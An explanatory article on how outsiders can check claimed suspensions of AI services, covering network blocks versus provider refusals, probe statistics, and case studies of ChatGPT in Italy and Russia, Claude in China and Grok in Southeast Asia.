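# Verifying claimed suspensions of AI model access from outside

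## What a suspension is and what an outsider can see of it

A suspension of an AI model is a withdrawal of some or all users' access to it that is meant to be reversible. Most people who use a large language model don't have a copy of it. The weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, are stored on servers that a company (the provider) owns or rents. Users send requests to those servers through a website, an app or an API, which is an interface for programs. The provider can therefore cut off access within minutes. A government can order the provider to do this, or order network operators to block the requests. Companies and governments have announced many such measures since 2023, and the announcement usually comes from whoever took the measure. The question is whether anyone else can tell that access has stopped.

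That depends heavily on what has stopped, because at least five different things go by the name of suspension.

### Five kinds of suspension

A **network block** is interference by a network operator, usually on a state's order, that stops requests before they reach the provider. The provider need not agree to the block or know about it. *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques* (Hall, Aaron and colleagues, 2023), written for the Internet Research Task Force, catalogues the methods. Some operators answer a request for a site's address with a false address, some silently discard traffic bound for a listed address, and some forge messages that make both ends close the connection. Smaller operators such as companies, schools and internet cafés also filter traffic, as do government departments. In October 2026, Sweden's Government Offices, which comprise the prime minister's office and the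 ministries, blocked the web versions of ChatGPT and Claude on work computers, according to bzh.life's *У Швеції заблокували ChatGPT і Claude на службових комп'ютерах урядовців*.

A **geographic refusal** feels much the same to the user, but here the request reaches the provider, which rejects it because it appears to come from a particular country. OpenAI's *Error codes* lists this case as error 403, "Country, region, or territory not supported". OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* also warns that using the services from such a country may lead the company to block or suspend the account itself.

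The **withdrawal of one model from a running service** leaves the website, the app, the API and other models working. A **withdrawal from selected customers** is narrower still, and everyone else notices nothing. An order for one can be carried out as the other. AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, and Anthropic disabled both for all users. Sometimes the customer stops using the service instead. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* says that President Trump directed federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, which did not require Anthropic to change anything on its servers.

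The last type is a **halt to a company's internal use**, in which a provider stops its own staff and automated systems from running a model that may never have been public. This doesn't affect customers or cause any outside request to fail. The weights normally stay where they were, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run them again.

### The path of a request

When a programmer requests an answer from a particular model through a provider's API, the request goes through six steps. Far fewer people can observe it after about the halfway point.

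To connect to the provider, a user's computer first looks up the numerical address that matches the provider's name. It sends a query to a domain name system (DNS) server, which her internet company often runs. If the query is unencrypted, every network between her and that server can read it. If she uses encrypted DNS, those networks can't read the query, but the DNS server still receives the name she looked up.

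Her computer then opens a connection to the address it received. Every operator that carries the traffic must read the source and destination addresses to deliver the packets. The destination address often identifies the site, but not always, because many sites can share one address.

The next step is the encryption handshake, in which the two ends agree on keys under a protocol called TLS. The opening message normally carries the site's name in plain text, so that a server hosting several sites knows which one the visitor wants. Hall and colleagues list China, Egypt, Iran, Qatar, South Korea, Turkey, Turkmenistan and the United Arab Emirates as states that censor widely by filtering on the site name. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) sets out a standard for encrypting the opening message as well. Under this standard, an observer on the line can still see which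 hosting company the user has reached, but the handshake no longer reveals which of that company's sites she is visiting.

Anyone with internet access in the right place can repeat the lookup, the connection and the handshake and note which step fails. Network operators can do this, and so can volunteers using software from measurement projects such as the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI). The place matters because a block in one country or on one mobile network is invisible from another. A test request's vantage point is the network, country and account from which someone sends it.

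After the handshake, all traffic is encrypted. The programmer logs in with a password or an API key, and the provider checks whether the account exists, whether it is in good standing and where it seems to be located. Her internet company can see packets going back and forth but cannot read them.

An API request names the model in a short piece of text, such as "gpt-audio-1.5". The programmer and the provider can read this name, and so can any intermediary that handles the request in readable form, such as a reseller that passes on users' requests under its own account. The company that answers at the provider's public address may also be such an intermediary. Rescorla and colleagues distinguish two arrangements. In one, that company ends the encryption itself and so handles the readable request. In the other, it relays the connection to a server behind it and sees only the unencrypted parts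 of the handshake. An outside user may not know which arrangement a given provider has chosen.

In the last step, a provider whose model is gone can return an error or let a different model, a fallback, answer in its place. An error may not show why the model is unavailable. In *The model gpt-4o-audio does not exist*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, priyata.kaneria describes an email from the company that promised access to that model until January 2027. A request for the model returned an error saying that it "does not exist or you do not have access to it". Another forum member replied that no model had ever had exactly that name, because the real names all included "preview", so the mistake was apparently in OpenAI's email. A user can therefore get the same error when the provider has withdrawn a model, when it has closed the model to that user's account alone, and when the model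 never existed.

A model suspension can be harder to detect from network data than an internet shutdown. A state can cut a region off by withdrawing the routes that tell other networks how to reach it, as Hall and colleagues describe, citing Egypt and Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2012. Networks announce routes to one another, so networks far outside the country see them disappear. When a provider removes one model, the site's name still leads to the same address, the connection opens and the handshake completes, so a network operator may see no change.

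Encrypted traffic can still reveal which model is in use, because packet sizes and timing remain visible and models differ in how they stream text. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, ran ten freely downloadable models on their own server, put 60 prompts to each in 100 separate sessions, and recorded the encrypted traffic of all 60,000 exchanges. A classifier trained on labelled examples then identified the model with 97.7% balanced accuracy (the share of each model's exchanges it recognised, averaged over the ten models). Guessing would give 10%. The classifier relied mostly on bursts, which are runs of consecutive packets in one direction, and could distinguish even two models built on the same base. Accuracy fell from 98.5% with five candidate models to 92% with 20. Rewording the prompts reduced it more,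 from 93.2% to 69.5%.

Commercial services also leak some information. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024) reports that an eavesdropper could tell from packet delays alone whether a user had asked GPT-3.5 for the first 50 numbers or for 50 random ones, even though OpenAI encrypts all such requests. However, the paper concerns the content of requests, not which model was running.

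Probably none of this helps someone who wants to check a suspension. The observer has to identify a user who still has access and monitor that user's connection, and also needs labelled traffic from the model, collected before the suspension. Pouryousef and colleagues tested a closed set of models. Their classifier always picks a model on its list, so it would mislabel a substitute that wasn't on it. An internet company working with the police might manage the check, but a journalist or an academic would have much more trouble.

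The five kinds of suspension therefore take hold at different points, and each leaves a different set of people able to test it.

| Kind of suspension | Where it takes hold | Who outside can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Network block | Usually name lookup, connection or handshake | Anyone on an affected network |
| Geographic refusal | The provider's servers, after the request arrives | Anyone who can send a request from the country |
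| One model withdrawn | Choice of model | Anyone whose account could use the model before |
| Selected customers cut off | Login or choice of model | Those customers |
| Internal halt | Inside the company; no outside request involved | Nobody, unless the company lets them in |

### One answer against many failures

Even a person well placed to test a claimed suspension can disprove it more easily than confirm it. If a provider says that it has suspended a model for everyone, a single answer refutes the claim, as long as the tester can confirm that the answer came from that model rather than a fallback and that the provider produced it after the announced time.

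Failures never add up to a proof in the same way. They can only limit how common the remaining access is, and the limit is easy to calculate. Let p be the share of accounts that keep access. A tester picks n accounts at random and sends one probe, a test request, from each. A single probe fails with probability 1 − p, so all n fail with probability

(1 − p)^n

Now ask how large p could be before an unbroken run of failures becomes implausible, say less than one chance in twenty. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

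p ≈ 3/n

After n failures and no success, the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. Three hundred failures put p below about 1%, but on a service with a million accounts, as many as 10,000 could still be getting answers.

Small exceptions are much harder to detect. Suppose the provider has an allow list of 50 accounts, out of a million, that keep access when everyone else is refused. Then p is 0.00005, and a tester needs 3/0.00005 = 60,000 random accounts for a 95% chance of hitting at least one of them. (Never drawing the same account twice reduces this to about 58,000.) The earlier sample of 300 probes would miss all 50 accounts 98.5% of the time.

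This is the favourable case, because the formula assumes that the tester draws accounts at random from all existing accounts, which nobody outside the provider can do. Testers use their own accounts, those of colleagues and volunteers, or new ones opened for the test, while a provider chooses the accounts on an allow list, such as those of government departments, large customers or security firms under contract. The two groups may not overlap, in which case every probe fails whatever the value of p, and 60,000 failures provide no more evidence about the list than 300 did. The bound then applies only to accounts of the kind the testers have.

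The probes are not independent either. If the provider decides access by country, 300 accounts in one country amount to roughly one observation. A probe can also fail for reasons unrelated to a suspension. OpenAI's *I'm traveling to a different country and I can't access ChatGPT* says users in supported countries sometimes get the unsupported-country error. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting model feature access issues* lists maintenance, security reviews and recent account changes among the reasons an account may temporarily lose a feature. A careful tester would request a second model from the same account at the same time. If only the second model responds, the problem is probably with the first model or the account's permission to use it, rather than the network or login.

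Network blocks are easier to test in this respect. Hall and colleagues observe that a censor can easily list the internet companies in its territory, and a tester can often make much the same list. If there are only a few dozen networks, the tester may be able to try each one instead of sampling. A tester can't do this with accounts, because there are millions of them and only the provider has the list.

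A tester who suspects that a suspension exempts some customers would do better to seek out the customers the provider had most reason to exempt than to collect more failed requests from others. One such customer who sends a request and publishes the result is more useful than any number of other customers.

### Four questions

A surviving answer counts against a claim only if the claim denied it. If a provider says that it has withdrawn a model from the public, a government department that still gets answers is no contradiction. Before testing anything one has to know what somebody actually asserted, and the same four questions serve for every case:

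1. Who stopped what? A state, a network operator, a provider or a customer may have acted, and may have stopped a website, one model or one access route, meaning any one way of reaching a model.
2. For whom?
3. From when?
4. On whose evidence?

On 26 October, the Swedish Government Offices, not OpenAI or Anthropic, blocked the web versions of ChatGPT and Claude on their own staff's work computers. Cybernews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude, citing security risks* says that officials may no longer use either service at work, but also that some staff keep both through a special platform for AI assistants. bzh.life names the platform as Intric and notes that the measure is not a complete ban on the models. The reports rely on Swedish broadcasters and on the Offices' own digital director, Mikael Wettercrantz. A network measurement from a flat in Stockholm would show both sites working,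 which is consistent with everything the Offices claimed. To test the claim itself, an outsider would need access to a ministry computer.

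## ChatGPT in Italy and Russia: refusal by the provider and blocking by the network

In spring 2023 ChatGPT stopped answering people in Italy, and in September 2026 its website stopped opening for many people in Russia. The two events looked very similar to users, but in Italy OpenAI refused access after a regulator objected to how the company handled personal data. In Russia the connection broke before it reached OpenAI, and the authorities announced nothing. Fairly simple tests can distinguish a provider's refusal from interference on the network, but they are much worse at showing who ordered the interference or how many people have lost access.

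### Italy's order and OpenAI's refusal

Italy's data protection authority, known as the Garante, issued its order at the end of March 2023 and opened an investigation under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. In its view, OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a mass scale to train its models (Kreitmeir and Raschky, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, 2024). The order addressed OpenAI rather than Italy's internet companies, and OpenAI complied by refusing visitors whose connections appeared to come from Italy. The refusal began around 1 April and ended in late April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

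The suspension of ChatGPT in Italy did not cut off all access to OpenAI's models. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, kept working there throughout.

Common usage also obscures whether a government or the provider cut off access. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the Garante "blocked" ChatGPT and add in a footnote that China, Russia and North Korea had already banned it. In Russia, however, OpenAI refused to provide the service. A count of "countries that have banned ChatGPT" based on such statements will combine states that interfere with traffic and states that OpenAI chooses not to serve.

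### What programmers' behaviour could show

Anyone in Italy with a browser could confirm that OpenAI was refusing access, but nobody outside the company could see how many people had lost the service, since some found other ways to reach it. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University, looked for effects of the loss on GitHub, the largest site where programmers store and share code. GitHub timestamps every change to a public project, so if programmers depended on ChatGPT, its sudden loss should be visible in what they produced.

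The study uses a difference-in-differences design. It takes the change in Italian programmers' output from just before the suspension to just after it, and subtracts the change over the same days among programmers in countries where ChatGPT still worked. Anything that affects Italy and the other countries equally, such as the approach of Easter, cancels out.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) first appeared while the suspension was in force. It compares 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release (a version of a program ready for others to install) fell by 1.2 percentage points on the first Monday and Tuesday of the suspension, from a usual daily rate of 2.4%. The abstract calls this a drop in output of around 50%. Three broader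 measures of activity showed no significant change, and users without a listed organisation showed no significant change on any measure.

A year later the two economists replaced that paper with a study of more than 36,000 users, adding Spain to the comparison, and the headline result disappeared. They measured whether each user produced anything on each day from 27 to 30 March and from 3 to 6 April. On an average day, about 23% of users did. The estimated effect of the suspension was a rise of 0.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.8, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 0.9 points to a rise of 2.1. Less experienced users (those with accounts opened in 2017 or later) seem to have produced slightly more without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. Across the whole sample, users did become less likely to close an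 issue, GitHub's term for a reported problem or task.

*Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the Italian suspension, estimates that productivity fell by 8.7% in the first week. Estimates for this one event therefore range from no overall effect to a halving of output. Different samples and definitions of output probably explain some of this variation. But even perfect data on output would not show how many people had lost access.

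The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose a share u of programmers used ChatGPT beforehand, a share c of those users kept access somehow, and losing ChatGPT changes a user's output by t per cent. If users and non-users are otherwise equally productive, the change across all programmers is roughly

u × (1 − c) × t

The data show only the average change in output across all programmers, which is the product of the share who lost ChatGPT and the average effect on each of them. If half of all programmers used ChatGPT and all of those users lost it, an overall fall of 8.7% means that each user's output fell by 17.4%. If half of the users kept access, it means a fall of 34.8% for each user who lost it. A result of zero could mean that most people kept access, that few had relied on ChatGPT, or that they worked equally well without it. Kreitmeir and Raschky also raise the possibility that it had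 been a distraction.

The researchers also looked for signs that people were trying to regain access. They used data on Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), services that can make a user appear to be in another country, and daily counts of users of Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. They used data from other EU countries to estimate how each series would have moved in Italy without the suspension, and compared the estimates with the actual figures. On Monday 3 April, searches about VPNs were 52.2 points above the estimate, and over the working week they averaged 20.6 points above it. These points are on Google's scale of relative search interest, so they are not percentages of all Italian searches.

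The Tor figures are weaker and a little odd. Ordinary Tor use barely changed, but use of Tor bridges, which are entry points missing from the public list, rose by about 9.4% (p = 0.04). Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that people chose bridges because firewalls have more trouble identifying them. However, OpenAI itself was refusing the connections, and a website receives traffic from the point where it leaves Tor, not the point where it entered, so a bridge would have helped only if Italian networks had also been filtering traffic. Some users may have been behind company firewalls that forbid Tor, or may have mistaken the suspension for a network block. The result may also be partly due to chance.

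A jump in searches is decent evidence that something happened in one country on one date. But the searches could have come from people OpenAI had turned away or from people who had read about the suspension in the news, and a network block would produce the same jump. The two economists had no daily figures on actual VPN use. *Beyond Code* adds that the rise in circumvention describes all internet users in Italy, not programmers in particular. One visit to the website from Milan was better evidence of whether OpenAI was refusing Italians than data from 36,000 GitHub accounts.

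### Russia, September 2026

Russia isn't on the list of countries where OpenAI offers ChatGPT. Until September 2026, OpenAI's servers received requests from Russian addresses, identified the country and returned error 403 with a notice that the service was unavailable there, according to AndroidInsider.ru's *Что стало с приложением ChatGPT на Android после блокировки в России* (2026). In Верпета's *В MWS AI допустили полную блокировку россиян в ChatGPT и Claude* (2026), Ivan Kopylov, a technical lead at the Russian company MWS AI, says the providers forbid use of ChatGPT and Claude from Russia and China but don't always enforce the rule carefully.

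On 6 September, the Russian outage tracker Detector404 recorded complaints from 27 regions, including Moscow, St Petersburg and Tatarstan, according to *В России могли начать блокировку ChatGPT* (The Moscow Times, 2026). Users said they couldn't open the site or the app or log in. Browsers now displayed a timeout or a connection reset instead of OpenAI's notice, with no explanation. On many Android phones the app froze at the OpenAI logo.

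Complaints show when a problem began and roughly where, but not what caused it. There were also fairly few of them for a service that millions of Russians had used, according to AppleInsider.ru's *В России заблокировали ChatGPT, который и без того не работал*, which reports several dozen an hour and hundreds a day. ChatGPT had also just had an outage. BAQ.KZ's *Доступ к ChatGPT начали блокировать в России* reports that OpenAI's status page listed widespread problems on 3 and 4 September, since resolved. However, Antipov (2026), in *В России появились новые проблемы с доступом к ChatGPT*, found no global incident on that page for 6 and 7 September that could explain trouble in Russia.

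The most useful evidence came from Comss, a Russian IT website whose staff tried to connect from five points in the country. Each time, the connection to chatgpt.com broke during the TLS handshake. Connections to other hostnames on the same server went through. AndroidInsider.ru reported that ab.chatgpt.com, api.chatgpt.com, openai.com and auth.openai.com still opened at the time of the check. AppleInsider.ru ran a smaller test on its staff's own Mac and iPhone, where the connection broke from a Russian IP address but the site worked normally from a foreign one.

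This pattern rules out a server failure, and it rules out Russian networks dropping all traffic to the server's numerical address, because either would also have made the other names on that server fail. It also counts against tampering with the name lookup, which usually produces a wrong address or none. The most likely cause is equipment that reads the site's name in the opening message of the handshake and cuts the connection when the name is chatgpt.com. mosregtoday.ru's *Не 403, а полный обрыв*, relaying another outlet, cites monitoring data that recorded this kind of filtering on 6 September. It attributes the restriction to the "technical means of countering threats", the filtering equipment that Russian operators must install under a 2019 law.

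Antipov was more cautious, writing on 7 September that nobody had published a reliable technical report with repeatable measurements, so it was too early to call the filtering proven or to attribute it to particular equipment. His caution seems right, though filtering by name remains the best guess. Most of the press coverage relies on Comss's checks, so half a dozen articles provide little more evidence than one set of tests. Five connection points are also very few for Russia, where OONI's volunteers tested twitter.com from 228 networks in about a month in early 2023.

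Roskomnadzor, the state agency that oversees Russia's internet, had not announced a block of ChatGPT when these articles appeared. In February, it told the news outlet RBC that it had received no decision from the competent bodies to restrict the service (*Роскомнадзор заявил, что не получал требований заблокировать ChatGPT*). That statement covered only decisions that had reached the agency by then, so it can't show whether ChatGPT was blocked in September. On 7 September, Мулько (2026) reported on the state broadcaster's website, in *В России фиксируют проблемы с доступом к ChatGPT*, that connections were failing in Russian networks. The only restrictions the article mentioned were OpenAI's own, on Russian addresses, so a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI was responsible.

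It is unclear how long the interference lasted. BFM.ru's *Сайт нейросети ChatGPT перестал открываться в России* (2026) reported on 7 September that access had returned after a few hours, whereas AndroidInsider.ru described a restriction still in force for some users. Both could be true if operators, or the filtering equipment on their networks, stopped interfering at different times. "Access returned" is also ambiguous, because a Russian whose connection recovers may receive OpenAI's refusal again. On 22 October Kopylov said the providers might shut Russians out completely after listing on a stock exchange. This suggests that some Russians could still use both services at the time, but he was talking about the companies' rules, not the network.

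### Telling a refusal from a block

A site's certificate is evidence that a refusal came from the AI provider. The site presents it when a browser opens an encrypted page, and only the site's operator, or a company acting for it, should be able to use it. An internet service provider can cut the encrypted connection but can't insert a convincing error page into it. A 403 page from chatgpt.com with a valid certificate therefore comes from OpenAI or a company acting for it.

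A broken connection carries no such signature. The browser can detect only that the connection closed or stopped responding. A state filter, a faulty router or the provider's own equipment can cause this.

| Observation | Geographic refusal | Network block | Provider outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | Correct address | Sometimes a false address or none | Usually correct |
| Encryption handshake | Completes | Often cut or left hanging | May complete or fail |
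| What the browser receives | The provider's own notice or error | Timeout, reset, or a block page from the network | Server error or timeout |
| Same site, supported country abroad | Works | Works | Usually fails too |
| Other names on the same server | Often refused too | May work | Often fail too |

No single row of the table is decisive, and a screenshot usually shows only one. The frozen logo on Russian phones, for example, was consistent with any of the three columns.

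Another test can show more firmly that connections are being blocked by name. The tester sets up a server abroad that has no connection to OpenAI, connects to it from inside Russia, and puts the name chatgpt.com in the opening message. She then repeats the connection with a harmless name. If only the first attempt fails, something along the route is reacting to the name, and OpenAI can't be the cause because its servers weren't involved. Comss's reported checks kept the server the same and changed the name. They leave open the possibility that OpenAI or its hosting company was dropping Russian connections to chatgpt.com, though this seems unlikely because OpenAI was already refusing users one step later.

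Even the stronger test can only trace the filtering to the equipment that does it. It can't show whether an official ordered the filtering, an operator acted alone, or somebody made a mistake.

### How OONI tests a website

OONI is the broadest public source of measurements like these. Since 2012 its volunteers have contributed more than a billion measurements from 25,000 networks in 241 countries and territories. By default OONI publishes each result almost immediately as open data, so anyone can download the record of a single test and check how far the connection got.

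The website test runs from both the volunteer's own connection, called the probe, and a control server on an uncensored network. It follows the same steps as a browser.

1. **Resolver.** The software identifies which name server the volunteer's device uses. OONI's *Web Connectivity* explains that it does this by looking up a special address that reveals the name server's own location on the internet. Only the probe takes this step.
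2. **Name lookup.** Probe and control each ask for the site's numerical addresses. A mismatch or an unexpected failure counts as a DNS anomaly.
3. **Connection.** Each tries to open a connection to those addresses. If the control succeeds where the probe fails, the result is a TCP/IP anomaly.
4. **Encryption.** For an encrypted site the probe attempts the TLS handshake. The detailed record shows whether the connection broke just after the opening message.
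5. **Page.** Each requests the page. OONI notes a failure if the probe receives nothing while the control succeeds. It notes a difference if the two receive different status codes, or if the length, the header names and the title all differ.

The software then labels the measurement. "OK" means that the two sides matched. "Confirmed blocked" applies only when the volunteer received a block page that OONI already had on file, or when the name lookup returned an address that OONI associates with censorship. Any other suspicious result is labeled an "anomaly". Tests that failed to run properly, sometimes because the site itself was down, have a separate label.

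OONI would probably never have labelled the kind of interference that Comss described as "confirmed". The connections broke without a block page or a false address, and OONI doesn't automatically confirm blocks from resets or timeouts. It leaves them marked as anomalies, however many there are. OONI gives a similar example from Pakistan in February 2023, when a probe reached the server of the German broadcaster DW but lost the connection immediately after the handshake's opening message. The guide treats this as apparent blocking but advises looking at many results from the same network. Bad Wi-Fi can cause a single failure, but the case for blocking is strong if every test on one network fails in the same way while other sites load.

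False alarms can occur because large websites send visitors to the nearest server, so the probe and the control may receive different addresses that are both correct. Many sites also show different pages in different countries, so OONI warns that differences between pages are an especially unreliable sign of blocking. Even a "confirmed" label can mislead about where a site is blocked. A test in Australia found the BBC "confirmed blocked" because the volunteer's device was using a Russian name server, which returned the Russian block page.

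Coverage depends on who runs the software, on which network and when. Volunteers tend to run more tests when a new block appears, which helps during the event, but there are few results from the days before it. To check a suspected interruption of a few hours, as in Russia, an investigator needs results from the same networks before and during it.

### Other measurements of the network

Censored Planet, a University of Michigan project, tests for blocking without volunteers in the country. Its researchers send requests from outside to servers inside and infer from the replies whether something along the route reacts to a forbidden name. This allows regular tests in places where running OONI would be risky, and the data are public. But many of the servers are in data centres or belong to internet companies, so the project may miss a filter close to home users. A faulty server can also look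 like censorship.

NetBlocks, a London-based monitoring group, publishes short alerts with charts, often within hours of an event, which makes it useful as an early warning. It generally doesn't publish the underlying measurements, so an outsider has to take more on trust than with OONI.

Cloudflare Radar uses traffic that passes through Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many sites. Its public charts show sudden falls in a country's traffic and how often connections from a country or network break at each stage. A rise in connections that break right after the handshake's opening message could be a sign of filtering by name, although automated scanners and browsers sometimes abandon connections too. The charts combine many websites, so they might not show a problem that affects only chatgpt.com.

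Routing data, which public archives such as RouteViews keep, can show that a whole region has been disconnected, though a damaged cable can produce similar data. Equipment that cuts off handshakes containing a particular name doesn't change any routes, so if the Comss findings are right, Russia's routing tables would have looked normal on 6 September.

### Claude in China: a page that loads

All these tools measure whether traffic gets through, but people easily turn the results into claims about access to a model. Voidly, a company that monitors censorship and also makes a VPN, did so in its *AI Services Censorship Report* (2026), which draws on 3,604 measurement events from OONI's web tests in 74 countries from 12 to 25 April 2026. In China, every test of chatgpt.com failed, while all 14 tests of claude.ai returned a normal response. Voidly concluded that Claude was reachable from China.

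Anthropic forbids the use of Claude from China, as Kopylov pointed out, but this is compatible with the test results. The tests suggest that the Chinese networks in the sample weren't blocking connections to claude.ai. They don't show what Anthropic does after the page loads, because OONI's test doesn't create an account, log in or send the model a question. Voidly acknowledges in its methodology that a service appears as "accessible" in its data even when the provider's own geographic restrictions prevent people in the country from signing up. The measurements therefore don't support Voidly's recommendation that businesses send their requests to Claude from China and to OpenAI from elsewhere, although Voidly says they do.

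OONI's test can miss such refusals. Under its rules, an error 403 in one country and a normal page in another should trigger a warning because the status codes differ. But there is no difference to detect if the front page loads everywhere and the site refuses users only at sign-up, or if the site also turns away the control server, for instance because the server looks like a bot. Voidly's Russian figures have the same limitation. In that fortnight of April, more than 90% of the tests of chatgpt.com in Russia raised no anomaly, although OpenAI was officially refusing Russian users.

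The Chinese result is also weak evidence about the network. Even if 14 independent tests all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence. Voidly warns that its tests are unevenly spread across internet companies. The sample sizes may also count batches of results rather than individual tests. For Pakistan, Voidly gives ChatGPT an anomaly rate of 28% from a sample of five, but five individual tests can only yield multiples of 20%.

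Voidly's "interference" category covers any anomaly rate above zero and below 50%. On this basis, the company lists interference with all five websites it examined in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Canada and Spain. False alarms explain these listings far better than undisclosed filtering in all five countries. If 4% of tests go wrong by chance, a country with 100 tests has a 98% chance of at least one anomaly, and a country with 14 tests has a 44% chance. Countries with more volunteers will therefore tend to look more censored. Voidly interprets Russia's fairly uniform rates of 3.8% to 8.1% across the five sites as a sign of filtering by internet companies, but ordinary measurement errors could produce similar rates.

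Those low rates still provide a baseline from before September. A sudden rise in failures for chatgpt.com, but not for openai.com, would stand out clearly against it. For Claude in China, the missing test is to send a question from a Chinese connection to Anthropic's own service and record the reply. The tester would also have to make sure the reply had not come through a reseller.

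## Grok in Indonesia, Malaysia and Turkey: announced blocks and what still worked

In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines each announced a block on Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised images. Grok has its own website, grok.com, and its own phone app. The social network X, which xAI owned at the time, also offers Grok inside its app and website, and X users can tag the account @grok, which replies in public. Reporters found at least one route that still seemed to work in each country, although some of their tests were rather weak.

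### Three blocks in one week

Indonesia acted first, on Saturday 10 January. VOI's *Komdigi Temporarily Blocks Access to Grok* reported that the communications ministry had cut off access to the "Grok application", which could mean the phone app alone or the whole service. Gizmodo's *The Fourth Most Populous Country in the World Just Reportedly Blocked Grok* describes a test that day that did not establish what, if anything, the ministry had blocked. With a VPN set to Indonesia, grok.com loaded and Grok's images were visible on X. Indonesian accounts were also still getting answers from @grok.

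A VPN is a poor way to test a network block. It sends the user's traffic through a server in the chosen country, usually in a data centre, so the traffic may never pass through the filters of home and mobile internet providers. Many VPN services also look up site names on their own name servers, which bypasses any block that works by returning false addresses. Gizmodo's test was better evidence of what xAI itself was doing. It suggests that the company was not refusing visitors who appeared to come from Indonesia, at least on the front page.

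eWeek's *Grok AI Still Operational in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* (2026), published on 19 January, mentions reports that the Indonesian block covered only the app and that the website still opened. It doesn't say who tested this or when. The result is technically plausible, since an app can contact its provider under a different name from the website, and a filter may list only one of the two names.

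Malaysia followed on 11 January. Wong (2026) reports in *Grok restricted in Malaysia as X fails to implement safeguards* that the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission had sent X and xAI formal notices on 3 and 8 January. X's replies relied mainly on users reporting harmful images. The commission considered this insufficient and ordered a temporary restriction. The same day, an AFP reporter in Kuala Lumpur sent Grok several prompts and got no response.

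A day later, the Malaysian site TRP got a different result. Its *MCMC Has Temporarily Blocked Musk's Grok AI (But Not Quite)* (2026) reports that internet companies had blocked the Grok app and website, but that Grok still worked inside X, in the mobile app and in a browser. Both findings can be true if the AFP reporter was using the Grok app or grok.com.

TRP attributes the continued access to a VPN, or possibly to a name server other than the internet company's own. It bases the VPN theory on Grok's answers, which is odd, because a reporter can check the phone to see whether a VPN is on. If one was on, the test has the same weakness as Gizmodo's. If not, the simplest explanation is that the internet companies hadn't restricted X at all. Communications minister Fahmi Fadzil said on 13 January that the restriction applied only to Grok, not to all of X, according to the national news agency,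 Bernama (2026).

Grok's statements about its own availability are very weak evidence. Users in Indonesia evidently received replies from @grok stating that it was restricted there. eWeek quotes another reply that described Malaysia's block as "pretty lightweight" and easy to bypass. A language model can produce such sentences from news coverage or the wording of the question, without any information about the user's connection. Receiving a reply, however, is evidence that a route works, provided that the user was in the country and not on a VPN.

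In the Philippines, officials announced a block on 15 January. Bloomberg's *Philippines to join Indonesia, Malaysia in blocking Grok AI* reports that all internet companies were to carry it out, and that Globe Telecom had received the order but was still clarifying how to implement it. BitPinas' *Philippines Blocks Access to Elon Musk's Grok AI* (2026) reports that by the following afternoon, users of local internet companies couldn't connect to Grok, and Globe's customers saw a notice in place of grok.com. Such a notice is stronger evidence of a deliberate block than a timeout would be. Grok remained available on X.

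Renato Paraiso, head of the Philippine cybercrime centre, acknowledged that the authorities could block only standalone websites. "Grok can still be accessed on X, and that's the challenge for us," he said in The News International's *Philippines blocks Elon Musk's Grok AI*. Replies from @grok are ordinary posts on X, and because the connection to X is encrypted, an internet provider can't filter out one account's posts. To stop them, a government would have to block X altogether, which none of the three governments did.

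| Country and dates of the block | Access route | What the test found | Date of test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, 10 January to 1 February | grok.com | Loaded, over a VPN | 10 January | Gizmodo |
| | grok.com | Reportedly opened | By 19 January, tester not named | eWeek |
| | Grok app | Reportedly blocked | By 19 January, tester not named | eWeek |
| | @grok account on X | Replied to local accounts | 10 January | Gizmodo |
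| Malaysia, 11 to 23 January | Not specified | No response | 11 January | AFP |
| | grok.com and Grok app | Blocked | 12 January | TRP |
| | Grok inside X, app and browser | Worked, possibly over a VPN | 12 January | TRP |
| Philippines, 16 to 21 January | grok.com | Blocked, with a notice on Globe | 16 January | BitPinas |
| | Grok inside X | Worked | 16 January | BitPinas |

A better test would not have cost much. A tester in the country uses a phone with a SIM card from each large operator, with the VPN off and the operator's own name server in use. The tester tries every route to Grok within the same hour and sends a question each time instead of only loading the page. A colleague abroad does the same, in case Grok is down everywhere.

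The end dates in the table are the ones the governments announced. Indonesia's is the least certain. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) reported on 1 February that the ban was over. But ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* says only that the ministry had begun processing a conditional restoration, so some users may have regained access later.

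Malaysia's announcement also made it unclear what the regulator had restricted. The Vibes' *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform* (2026) reports that the commission was lifting restrictions on "the Grok application on the X platform", the route TRP had found open. The regulator may have ordered more than the internet companies could carry out, but it more likely worded the statement loosely.

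### Turkey: some posts, and an order nobody enforced

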